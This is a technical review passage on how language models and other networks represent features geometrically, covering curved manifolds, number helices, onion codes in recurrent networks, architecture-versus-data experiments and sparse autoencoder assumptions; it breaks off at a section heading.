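For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves more of what the model needs than the principal components, which are the directions with the most variance. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula cannot fit arbitrary data. The original helix does worse than principal components on the last three tasks, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in other ways. Other researchers have argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of neuron-level heuristics rather than a single algorithm.

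### Counting characters on a curve

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have a maximum line length. To predict where such a line will break, a language model has to infer the maximum from earlier lines, count the characters since the last break, and check whether the next word fits. It has to do this even though its input tokens don't come with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

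Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Deleting these six dimensions hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the true count's average with another count's average, within the same dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a single "count" direction.

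Several attention heads compare the count with the line width. The query comes from the current token and carries the count, while the key comes from an earlier line break and carries the width. A head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. In a simplified version, both numbers lie on a circle with 2 degrees per character, and the head turns the count forward by 10 degrees. The dot product of count i and width k is then

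cos(2(k − i − 5)°),

which is largest when five characters remain, whatever the width. If both numbers lay along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k. It would grow with the count but would have no peak near the end of the line.

The cosine is still 0.985 when the count is five characters away from the peak, so one circle gives only a rough estimate. Extra dimensions allow more curvature and a sharper comparison. Haiku also uses several heads with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but adding two others separates these cases.

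The final decision about whether the next word fits on the line is close to linear. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. A flat boundary between "fits" and "does not fit" predicted real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Each of the important heads in the first layer also writes roughly along one direction, and the count curve appears only when their outputs are summed.

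Gurnee and colleagues used this account to predict a way to disrupt the model's output. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction, whereas most of the other 180 pairs of characters had a moderate effect.

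This is one of the most detailed accounts of a curved feature in a large model, but it covers only one task in one model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared open models on the same task and found that model size alone does not determine how well they predict line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the analysis on open models and differs from Anthropic's account on at least one point, so other models may not share all the details.

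### Why one quantity takes up several dimensions

One problem with storing a character count along a line is that normalisation makes large counts hard to tell apart. Suppose an activation is (1, n), where n is the count and the 1 stands for everything else in the stream. After normalisation, only the angle matters. Counts 1 and 2 are 18 degrees apart, but counts 149 and 150 are less than 0.003 degrees apart. Smaller steps would spread the counts more evenly, but the whole line would still fit within 180 degrees. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a curve that winds through several dimensions has no such limit, so neighbouring counts can stay distinct without very long vectors.

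The other extreme, giving each of the 150 counts its own orthogonal direction, would be wasteful. Gurnee and colleagues regard the six-dimensional curve as a compromise. In their simplified model, each point should resemble its neighbours and be orthogonal to all others, which is easy in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions has ripples, meaning that cosine similarity falls below zero as two points move apart and then rises again, as it does for Haiku's character counts. The waves that produce this pattern are closely related to those that explain the circle of months.

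Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give another reason in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, based on what later layers can read. If the network stores a value z between 0 and 1 along a straight line, every linear reading of it rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant as z increases. If the network stores z on the curve (1, z, z²), a linear reading can also compute z − z², which is largest at z = 0.5, so a later neuron can detect values near 0.5 with one dot product. Linear wiring can therefore favour curves as well as the directions that Elhage and colleagues expected.

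Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of possible values together with a distance between them. If similar values have similar representations and no two values share one, the representation must have the same topology as the feature, so a range of years becomes an open curve and the colour wheel becomes a loop. They also prove that if the cosine similarity between the representations of nearby values falls with distance in a regular way, length along the curve is proportional to the distance between values. A researcher comparing two years should therefore measure along the curve, not straight across it.

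In GPT-2 Small, the years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years were further apart than earlier ones, so the spacing did not match the calendar. Distances fitted much better (a correlation of 0.99) when Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as that from 1900 to 1901. They tried this formula after the simpler one had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

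They also found that the circles of days and months in Mistral look neat partly because only two dimensions are plotted. Along a third dimension, the points rise and fall. A researcher who dismisses the smaller components as noise could miss part of the shape that the model uses.

### Whether a curve inside a subspace is linear

The paper by Engels and colleagues, first titled "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear", prompted the Anthropic update in which Chris Olah argued that linear features only need to add and scale, and may have several dimensions. The circle of days can meet both requirements. It occupies a small subspace to which other features can be added, and each point on it can grow or shrink along its own ray from the origin. The GPT-2 circles fit this description well, because their largest component measured intensity and their overall shape resembled a cone.

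On this view, a curved feature is like a continuous family of one-dimensional features. "Monday" still has a direction, and a probe or steering vector for Monday can still work. Olah suggested continuity would justify treating the family as one feature, for example if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. The experiment with "very late on Monday" had much the same result. Engels and colleagues accept Olah's distinction, and their paper's title now includes thequalifier "one-dimensionally" before "linear".

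Olah's reply preserves the hypothesis by making it less specific. If features can have any shape inside a small subspace, researchers can no longer infer from the word "linear" which shape to look for, and a probe can easily obscure that shape, as the high R² for the character count shows. But experiments can still test the revised hypothesis, which requires that features add and that length represent intensity.

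### Storage by size in small recurrent networks

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case where a vector's length does not represent a feature's intensity. They studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and keep a single state vector. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30 and then repeat them in order. Even the smallest network repeated 95% of sequences without error.

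To find out how, Csordás and colleagues tried to edit the state so that the network would repeat a different sequence. They tested three hypotheses. The network might keep a separate subspace for each position in the sequence, it might keep one for each pair of neighbouring tokens, or it might give a token the same direction in every position and record the position by the vector's length. The table shows the share of edits that worked, by the number of dimensions in the state.

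| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Position as length | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Csordás and colleagues call storage by length an "onion" representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. For example, let the token A be +1 and B be −1, and multiply each successive token by 0.4. The sequence A, B, B becomes

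1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44.

The result is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second is B. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also B. This works for sequences of any length, within the limits of numerical precision, because with a factor below 0.5 the combined size of all later tokens is smaller than the size of the current one.

A linear probe can't read the second token from this number. The possible values for three tokens fall into four groups, around −1.4, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.4, in which the second token is B, A, B and A respectively. No single threshold separates the As from the Bs. In the 64-dimensional GRUs, linear probes recovered 1% of sequences, a small nonlinear network recovered 4%, and a probe that read and removed one token at a time recovered 97%.

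The network's gates produce these lengths. A GRU updates its state by

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜuₜ,

where uₜ carries the new input and the gate zₜ, between 0 and 1, has a separate value for each coordinate. Suppose the gates of all coordinates close together, with values of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.1 for three tokens. The first token's share of the final state is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.54, the second's is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the third's is 0.1, so each is less than half the one before. The small networks' gates closed gradually in this way. In the largest network, different coordinates closed sharply at different times. A coordinate that closes after the second token keeps that token and ignores the rest, which gives each position its own subspace.

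The same equation allows both solutions, and which one a network learned depended partly on how many dimensions it had. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction in each of nine positions takes 270 directions, while storage by length takes only 30. The choice also depended on feedback from the network's output. A GRU normally receives each token it has just repeated, so it can subtract that token from its state. When Csordás and colleagues withheld this feedback, 64-dimensional networks still solved the task, but linear probes now recovered 89% of sequences.

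The last row of the table does not by itself establish storage by length, because the length-based edit also worked in large networks that had a subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the edit can imitate the large networks' gates, since it can scale each coordinate differently. The case for storage by length therefore depends on the small networks, where both linear edits failed. Nonlinear methods also call for caution because Sutter and colleagues found that flexible nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, while linear maps followed the network's actual performance more closely. The length-based edit is much less flexible than those maps. When Csordás and colleagues stopped it from learning how scale changes with position, accuracy in the 64-dimensional networks fell from 87% to 21%.

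An onion representation is still linear in one respect. Its state is a sum of vectors, one for each token in its position, so it satisfies the additive formula that Garg and colleagues call linear representation. It fails their other condition, linear accessibility, because no probe vector can read a token in the middle of the sequence. It also breaks Olah's rule that a longer vector means a more intense feature, because a longer vector for A means that A came earlier in the sequence.

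### Whether transformers could store features by size

Csordás and colleagues believe that onions could arise in transformers but did not test this. Normalisation might prevent them, because a transformer layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, which removes its overall length. RMSNorm, for example, turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector.

Normalisation rules out a code based on total length alone, but not an onion, which depends on the relative sizes of its parts. If the stream contains one unit of A and 0.4 units of B, rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so A remains 2.5 times as large.

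The stream's overall length can also have an indirect effect, because layers add their outputs to the stream before normalisation. Adding an orthogonal vector of length 1 turns a stream of length 2 by 27 degrees, but a stream of length 10 by only 6 degrees. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that in transformers with LayerNorm, direction mainly determines where attention goes, while length affects how strongly later layers process the input and carries some information about a word's depth in the sentence structure. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis that may not hold for RMSNorm.

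The task probably matters more than normalisation. A GRU has to fit the whole sequence into one vector, whereas a transformer's attention heads can look back at each earlier token. Onions also suit only storage that the network reads in order, and most features in a language model have to be available whenever a later layer needs them. However, large models have many more features than dimensions, and a shortage of dimensions led the small GRUs to store position by length. The GRU result shows that gradient descent can produce onions, but without an experiment on transformers, it gives little indication of how common they are in language models.

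### What each finding contradicts

Lee and colleagues list six papers with counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, including one that found a spiral arrangement of the periodic table in LLaMA3 70B. Some of the counterexamples affect more of the hypothesis than others.

| Finding | What it contradicts | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Circles of days and months | Every feature is a single direction | Features add, and length means intensity |
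| Number helix | Every feature is a single direction | A line as one part of the representation |
| Character-count curve | An accurate linear probe implies a single direction | A flat boundary for the final decision |
| Onions in small GRUs | Length means intensity, and linear probes can read every feature | Addition, and separate subspaces in larger GRUs |

None of them settles whether the vast majority of features are directions. Researchers would need to know how many features a model has and what share are curved. The search by Engels and colleagues found too few clear examples to give an estimate.

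### Doubts about tidy structure in general

Circles, helices and onions are all orderly, and each has its own formula. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that ordinary training produces such orderly representations. They suggest that a network may split one concept into several unrelated mechanisms (fracture) and let things that should be independent interfere with one another (entanglement).

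Kumar and colleagues draw their main evidence from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Each image came from a small network that turned a pixel's coordinates into a colour, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks behind the chosen images. One network produced a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained the same architecture by gradient descent, starting from new random weights, and it reproduced the skull almost perfectly.

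Each neuron has one value for every pixel, so its behaviour can be plotted as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted. Changing one of its weights could open the skull's mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns, and changing a weight distorted the picture.

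A rotation might have hidden tidy features from view in individual neurons, as it can in a residual stream. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by plotting principal components and changing the weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved one changed in meaningful ways. A difference in coordinates alone is therefore unlikely to explain the contrast between the two networks.

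The comparison is less informative about language models. Each network had to produce only one image, so the trained network never had to reuse symmetry on a second face. Users had also selected the evolved network over many generations, and that process may favor networks that vary in sensible ways. The five-process transformers that Shai and colleagues studied could benefit from separating the parts of their data, because the parts recurred in many combinations.

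For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer mostly indirect evidence. When they asked GPT-3 to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it answered correctly in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 all three times. They infer that the model used different mechanisms for the two sums, but they collected only six answers from an old model and did not examine its activations. They acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that fracture could persist without visible errors, as it did in the skull network. Experiments on activations could test this, for instance by checking whether a number helix fitted to sums about pencils also works for sums about chickens.

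## Architecture or data: what changes when only one is varied

Kantamneni and Tegmark found the number helix in three transformers, all trained on ordinary text, so either the architecture or the text could be responsible. To tell the two apart, Fu and colleagues compared how models of about 300 million parameters represent whole numbers after training on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They changed the architecture, the optimiser, the text or the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and kept the rest the same.

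### Periodic patterns and readable remainders

The tokeniser gives every number from 0 to 999 its own token, so each number has one vector in the model's embedding table. Fu and colleagues looked for periodic patterns among these vectors with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly they repeat every T numbers. They also trained linear probes to read a number's remainder after division by T, which for T = 10 is its last digit. They scored the probes by Cohen's kappa,

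κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe.

Every model trained on ordinary text had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Such peaks might seem to guarantee that a probe can read the remainder, but they do not. Suppose a model places each number n on a line at

e(n) = A × (remainder of n after division by 2) + B × (n/2, rounded down).

With A = 1, two choices of B give these positions:

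| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B = 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |

In both rows the odd numbers average exactly 1 more than the even numbers, so the pattern with period 2 is equally strong. When B = 0.1, a threshold of 0.6 separates odd from even perfectly. When B = 10, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and no threshold classifies more than four of the six correctly. With all 1,000 numbers, the best possible accuracy would be 50.1%.

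Fu and colleagues prove that, for any T, the periodic pattern can be as strong as we like while no linear classifier does noticeably better than guessing. They also state that no linear probe can beat guessing if the pattern is absent. This is true of the logistic regressions they used, but not of every linear classifier. For example, if the numbers 0 to 5 sit at −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2, the odd and even numbers both average zero, yet a threshold at zero correctly classifies four of the six as odd or even.

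A probe's success depends on how far apart the groups are relative to the spread within each group. The LSTM trained by Fu and colleagues had a stronger period-10 pattern than their transformer, but even in the best direction, its ratio of between-group to within-group variance was about a hundred times smaller.

### Changing the architecture and the optimiser

The table gives kappa for the last digit, in percent. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer recurrent models, and Mamba-2 is also a state-space model. AdamW is a common variant of Adam.

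| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not tested | near 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | not tested | 39 |

Recurrence does not explain the LSTM's failure, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too. Unlike the LSTM, they have residual connections and normalisation. Adding residual connections alone raised the LSTM's kappa from chance to 39% for last digits and to 85% for odd and even numbers.

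This result shows that a linear readout before the softmax was not enough to make last digits linearly readable, because the LSTM also scored tokens by dot products and even used its embedding table as its unembedding matrix.

The reason residual connections helped is less clear. They may have made a deep network easier to train, although a 4-layer LSTM did no better than the original 12-layer one. The LSTM also had no normalisation and only about half as many parameters as the transformer outside the embedding table. Either difference could account for some of the remaining gap.

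Muon gave higher scores than AdamW for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, but slightly lower scores for Mamba-2. Fu and colleagues used the same learning rates for every architecture, so the best optimiser for each might change with tuning. The differences in score could also partly reflect speed. They also probed eight public models, including GPT-2, a Mamba model and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Most of these were trained on far more text, and all eight scored above 99% for the last digit.

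### Changing the text

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and Muon, and removed different kinds of information from training.

| Change | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number visible to any other | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
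| Every number drawn at random | near 0 |

The researchers hid numbers from one another by blocking attention between them, leaving the text unchanged. In the swap, they replaced each text's numbers with a run of numbers from other texts. These numbers still followed one another in a natural order but were unrelated to the words around them. The random draws preserved only how often each number occurs.

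The periodic peaks survived all these changes, so number frequencies are enough to produce them. The remainders became less readable as the surrounding words, other numbers and longer context were each removed. This fits the theory of Karkada and colleagues, which derives geometry from which words occur together. But word2vec vectors trained on the same text reached only 29.3%, so the transformer extracted more from these statistics.

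Probe scores for remainders also depended on the divisor. The transformer with unchanged text scored 96.1% for telling odd from even numbers but near zero for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9. It scored only 63.5% for division by 5, although a probe that identifies the last digit 87% of the time also gives the remainder after division by 5 at least that often, for a kappa of at least 84%. The direct probe probably did worse because it must use a single linear score for all numbers ending in 3 or 8, for example, and those two groups need not lie on the same side of the others. Whether the representation looks linear therefore depends on which labels the probe is trained to predict, as it did for the Othello network.

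Fu and colleagues also trained two of the models further on addition. The model first trained on unchanged text learned faster than the one first trained on text with random numbers. This is only weak evidence that the geometry helps, because randomizing the numbers also removed everything else the model could have learned about them from the text.

### Changing how numbers are split into tokens

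In another set of experiments, transformers learned only from addition problems. When numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokeniser split into groups of three, probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfect under both optimisers. When all numbers and sums were below 1,000, so that each was one token, the probes stayed near chance, and the periodic patterns varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights.

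This is because splitting a number into tokens makes addition wrap around. To add 1,700 and 2,600, the network has to combine the tokens 700 and 600 into 300 and carry 1. Every output token is therefore a sum that resets to 0 on reaching 1,000. A circular arrangement suits such sums, whereas a sum below 1,000 never wraps around.

Long numbers could also have been the cause, so Fu and colleagues compared two tokenisers on six-digit addition. Readable remainders appeared with three-digit tokens but not when most numbers were single tokens. Training in base 15 also produced readable remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, while training in base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network can split arithmetic in base 10 or 15 into two smaller cycles, such as cycles of length 2 and 5 for base 10, but cannot do so in base 16 because 16 is a power of 2. The results fit this explanation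 but cover only three bases.

Changing the tokenisation changes the sequence that the transformer has to predict but leaves the sums and the transformer the same, so tokenisation does not fit neatly under architecture or data.

### Attention and the dominant direction

A property such as the last digit involves only a small part of a model's activation space. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared the overall shape of the residual stream in transformers and state-space models. They analysed about 500,000 activations per model from two transformers (Pythia and Falcon), two state-space models (Mamba and FalconMamba), and Jamba2, a hybrid with both attention and Mamba layers. They used three measures:

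- The share of variance along the first principal component.
- IsoScore, which is 1 if the variance is equal in all directions and 0 if it all lies along one line.
- Effective rank, exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ is each singular value divided by their sum. The singular values measure how far the activations extend along each principal direction. Two equal values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 9 and 1 give about 1.4.

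In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a large share of the variance. The state-space models spread their variance much more evenly and had a higher effective rank in all but the final layers. The contrast was similar for models of other sizes and for Llama and Qwen transformers.

The best evidence that attention is responsible comes from Jamba2, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers. The share of the first component rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed. Both kinds of layer write to the same residual stream and learned from the same text with the same optimiser, so none of these can explain the difference.

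One sentence in the paper conflicts with this account. It says that IsoScore rises after attention, which would mean a more even spread. This is probably a slip, since the same sentence reports a fall in effective rank and a larger first component, and the figure caption also says the first component becomes more dominant.

The dominant direction may also reflect a few unusual tokens rather than an uneven distribution of all tokens. Kaul and colleagues found that the standard softmax in attention heads is associated with extreme values on the first token of a text. If one token in 300 had an activation 100 times as long as the others, always in the same direction, those tokens would contribute about 97% of the variance. Repeating the measurements without first tokens would show how much of the effect remains.

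### Similar subspaces for facts

This contrast in overall shape hardly affected how many dimensions individual facts needed. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used Hernandez and Andreas's method to train rank-constrained probes on facts such as people's occupations and countries' capitals. Probes with the same number of dimensions were about equally accurate on Pythia and Mamba. Deleting the leading principal components also reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both models, so the transformer's dominant direction doesn't seem to hold an unusual share of this information.

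Another test passed activations through an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The two architectures degraded in much the same way at each width, except that Mamba's last layer was far more sensitive.

In the best-matching layers, the models' representations were more alike for facts of one type (average CKA similarity 0.78) than for general web text (0.52). Pythia and Mamba also tended to place the same tokens close to one another. Pythia reached this similarity after about 4% of its training, while the overall shape of its representations took about 25% to settle.

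These results count against attention as the reason facts occupy small subspaces, but they do not identify the actual reason. Pythia and Mamba learned from the same text, the Pile, and both have a residual stream and a linear readout, any of which could have produced the similarity. The probes also measured only what information could be read from the representations, without testing whether the models used it.

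### Replacing learned weights with random ones

In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned weights of 21 models with random ones. They measured the effective rank of the final-layer activations within a text, as a fraction of the largest possible value. The table gives the averages for three standard ways of drawing random weights.

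| Weights | Transformers | State-space and similar models | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.416 | 0.274 | 0.281 |
| Random (Gaussian) | 0.233 | 0.705 | 0.689 |
| Random (Xavier) | 0.073 | 0.654 | 0.633 |
| Random (Kaiming) | 0.100 | 0.663 | 0.627 |

With random weights, the state-space group had three to nine times the effective rank of the transformers, but training reversed the order. Recurrent models spread their activations the most before training, so their lower rank afterward does not show that recurrence itself forces a network to compress its output.

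The replacement differed slightly between models. The transformers always kept their learned token embeddings, while two of the three methods also randomised the embeddings of the other models. To check whether this mattered, Hoang and colleagues treated Pythia and Mamba identically, and Mamba still had the higher rank. They also built new, untrained 24-layer networks, in which the transformer had ranks of 0.16–0.27 and Mamba had a rank of 0.91.

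Individual models depart from the averages. Qwen2.5-32B, a transformer, had a higher rank with Gaussian random weights (0.554) than after training (0.372). Since the 21 models also differ in training text and recipe, the averages for trained models cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

Mamba2 and Mamba2Attn allow a closer comparison, since both have 2.7 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. Mamba2Attn has attention in 6 of its 64 layers. This hardly changed the final effective rank, which was 0.180 in Mamba2 and 0.160 in Mamba2Attn, but it made the location of a requested item much easier to read from the final activation. Hoang and colleagues gave each model a list of 35 random keys and values and asked for the value of one key. A linear probe identified the key's place in the list 55% of the time in Mamba2 and 91% in Mamba2Attn, compared with 9% for guessing.

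Random weights may also influence which features a network learns. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which two properties, such as colour and shape, predicted the label equally well. The trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape, and shape much more clearly than texture. In each case, a linear probe could read the favoured property more easily even before training.

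In a task without images, a network relied more on an easy, linear feature of the input that was right 80% of the time than on a difficult, nonlinear one that was right 90% of the time. This is evidence of a bias toward features that are already linearly readable before training. The bias may not be specific to one architecture, because two quite different image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, ranked colour, shape and texture in the same order. Hermann and Lampinen also found that the similarity between two networks' representations depended much more on the task than on the architecture.

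### Matching features between a transformer and a state-space model

Sparse autoencoders offer a more detailed comparison, because researchers can try to match individual features. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, did this for Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features they found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity:

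J = tokens on which both features are active / tokens on which at least one is active.

They called a pair aligned if J exceeded 0.35, and 99.98% of Mamba's features met this threshold. They concluded from this that architecture has a negligible effect on the concepts a model learns.

The similarities are too low to support such a strong conclusion. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens pass the threshold with only 52 tokens in common, since 52/148 = 0.351. Scores across the whole study ranged only from 0.23 to 0.41, and Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing them.

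They acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs or untrained networks, which matters because features that are often active will overlap by chance. If two unrelated features are each active on a share p of tokens, their expected similarity is about p/(2 − p), which exceeds 0.35 once p is above 0.52. Sparse autoencoder features should be active much less often than that. But almost all of 12,288 supposedly specific features had best matches between 0.35 and 0.41, which is odd, and one possible explanation is that the features were active very often.

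The autoencoders also differed in size. Pythia's had 32,768 features, more than Mamba's, which gave each Mamba feature more candidates to match. Mamba's smaller dictionary could also have forced unrelated patterns into one feature. Nagaraj and colleagues describe a Mamba feature that responded to web addresses, hyphens in school grades and foreign words. They suggest that Mamba's limited memory caused the mixture, but the autoencoder could just as well have caused it. The study adds little to the evidence from probes that the two architectures store similar information.

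### Predictions, activations and weights

The answer also depends on where researchers measure the geometry. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared models by the distances between their predicted probabilities for different contexts, which do not depend on activation coordinates. Picozzi trained a transformer and two kinds of recurrent network, each at two sizes, on eight pairs of artificial languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and were equally hard to predict, but differed in their rules for which token follows which.

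Changing the language accounted for more than 99% of the expected change in geometry, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. This is one of the clearest separations of architecture from data, but the result is almost inevitable, because networks that predict a language equally well must assign nearly the same probabilities and so have nearly the same distances between those probabilities.

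Activations can differ more between models than predictions can. Across ten public models, Picozzi found that the models' distances had an average rank correlation of 0.88 when measured on predictions, but only 0.62 when measured on middle-layer activations. Architecture could explain some of the extra disagreement, but these models also had different training texts and recipes.

A large enough change in training data also affects activations. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares models trained on English, program code and binary data, testing them all on the same English sentences. The binary models used only about three effective dimensions, the Python models spread their variance widely, and the English models fell in between. Some of the difference may come from how unlike the test sentences were to the other models' training data.

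Ordinary training settings can affect the unembedding matrix more than either architecture or data. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small transformers, varying one setting at a time, in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. The table gives the effective rank of the unembedding, as a percentage of the maximum, in models with 28 million parameters.

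| What they changed | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| Position of the normalisation step | 74.4 or 75.9 |
| Activation function (three options) | 72.9 to 77.2 |
| Training text (the Pile or C4) | 74.4 or 75.0 |
| Separate or shared embedding and unembedding | 74.4 or 81.0 |

Weight decay, which keeps weights small, and batch size had larger effects. Among models of this size with nearly the same loss, the effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80%. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches, frequent tokens dominate the updates and push many unembedding vectors in similar directions. The Pile and C4 are both large collections of mostly English text, so the similar scores of models trained on them do not show that data is unimportant. The experiments also left out the middle layers, where most probing is done, and no model had more than 75 million parameters outside its embeddings.

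### What follows from architecture, data or both

No single answer covers all the properties in these experiments.

| Property | What changed it | What made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic peaks in number embeddings | Training only on short sums | Architecture, optimiser, removal of context |
| Linearly readable last digits | Residual connections, context, tokeniser | Attention or modern recurrence |
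| Share of variance in one direction | Attention | Model size |
| Dimensions needed for a fact | Nothing tested so far | Attention or a state-space layer |
| Distances between predictions | Rules of the language | Architecture |
| Effective rank of the unembedding | Batch size, weight decay | Activation function, position of normalisation |

Of these properties, the dominant direction most clearly depends on the architecture. Periodic peaks and the geometry of predictions depend mostly on the data. Readable last digits depend on both, because the text has to contain the relevant statistics and the network has to be able to learn them in a linear form. Effective rank at the final layer also depends on both, since training can reverse the architectures' initial order.

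Residual connections can't be necessary for all flat structure, because ordinary recurrent networks came close to the factored form in Shai and colleagues' experiments. They may matter more when the relevant statistics are weak or the network is deep. Architecture alone also does not determine the outcome, since the same GRU design stored sequences using vector length when small and separate subspaces when large.

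The missing experiment would vary residual connections, normalisation and attention independently. So far, models that lack one of these usually lack another, as the LSTM does, and nearly all public transformers and state-space models have both residual connections and normalisation. Two options for each component would give eight architectures. Training each on two contrasting texts from three random starts would take 48 runs, not counting those needed to tune the learning rates. Deep networks are hard to train without residual connections, so researchers would need to compare models at the same loss as well as after the same number of steps.

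*Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides some of the groundwork at larger scale. It describes 64 models of three sizes, trained from scratch to compare the skills that different architectures learn. Models of the same size and token budget share their data order, random seed, tokeniser, depth and width, and three of the recurrent designs also match in memory size. Running the same probes and variance measurements on these models would compare attention with recurrence much more fairly than the public models allow. Separating the effects of residual connections from those of normalisation would still require new training runs.

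## Whether sparse autoencoders survive features that are not single directions

The circle of days and the number helix are each one feature that needs several dimensions, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes activations as sums of single directions. An SAE can still reconstruct these activations accurately, but it may spread one feature over many units, so a researcher who inspects the units one at a time could miss it.

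### What the objective assumes

If z is the list of strengths that an SAE assigns to an activation h, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation, the encoder and decoder compute

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z),

where S is a sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the strengths, and λ sets its weight. Researchers call each entry of z a latent, and a latent is active when its strength is above zero.

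The decoder and sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rest on the assumption that an activation is a weighted sum of a few fixed directions. The encoder adds the assumption that one dot product and a threshold are enough to detect each direction. In Garg and colleagues' terms, an SAE needs both linear representation and linear accessibility, so it could fail on the onion codes of small GRUs.

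The function σ adds assumptions of its own, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, point out. With ReLU, or with JumpReLU, which has a learned cut-off, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. In a two-dimensional test, the best latents scored a perfect F1 of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but at most 0.5 on one that it could not. (F1 falls with both false alarms and misses.)

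TopK, another common choice, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Its boundaries are more flexible, but it allows the same number of latents for every input. Hindupur and colleagues tested it on clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

### Many latents for one circle

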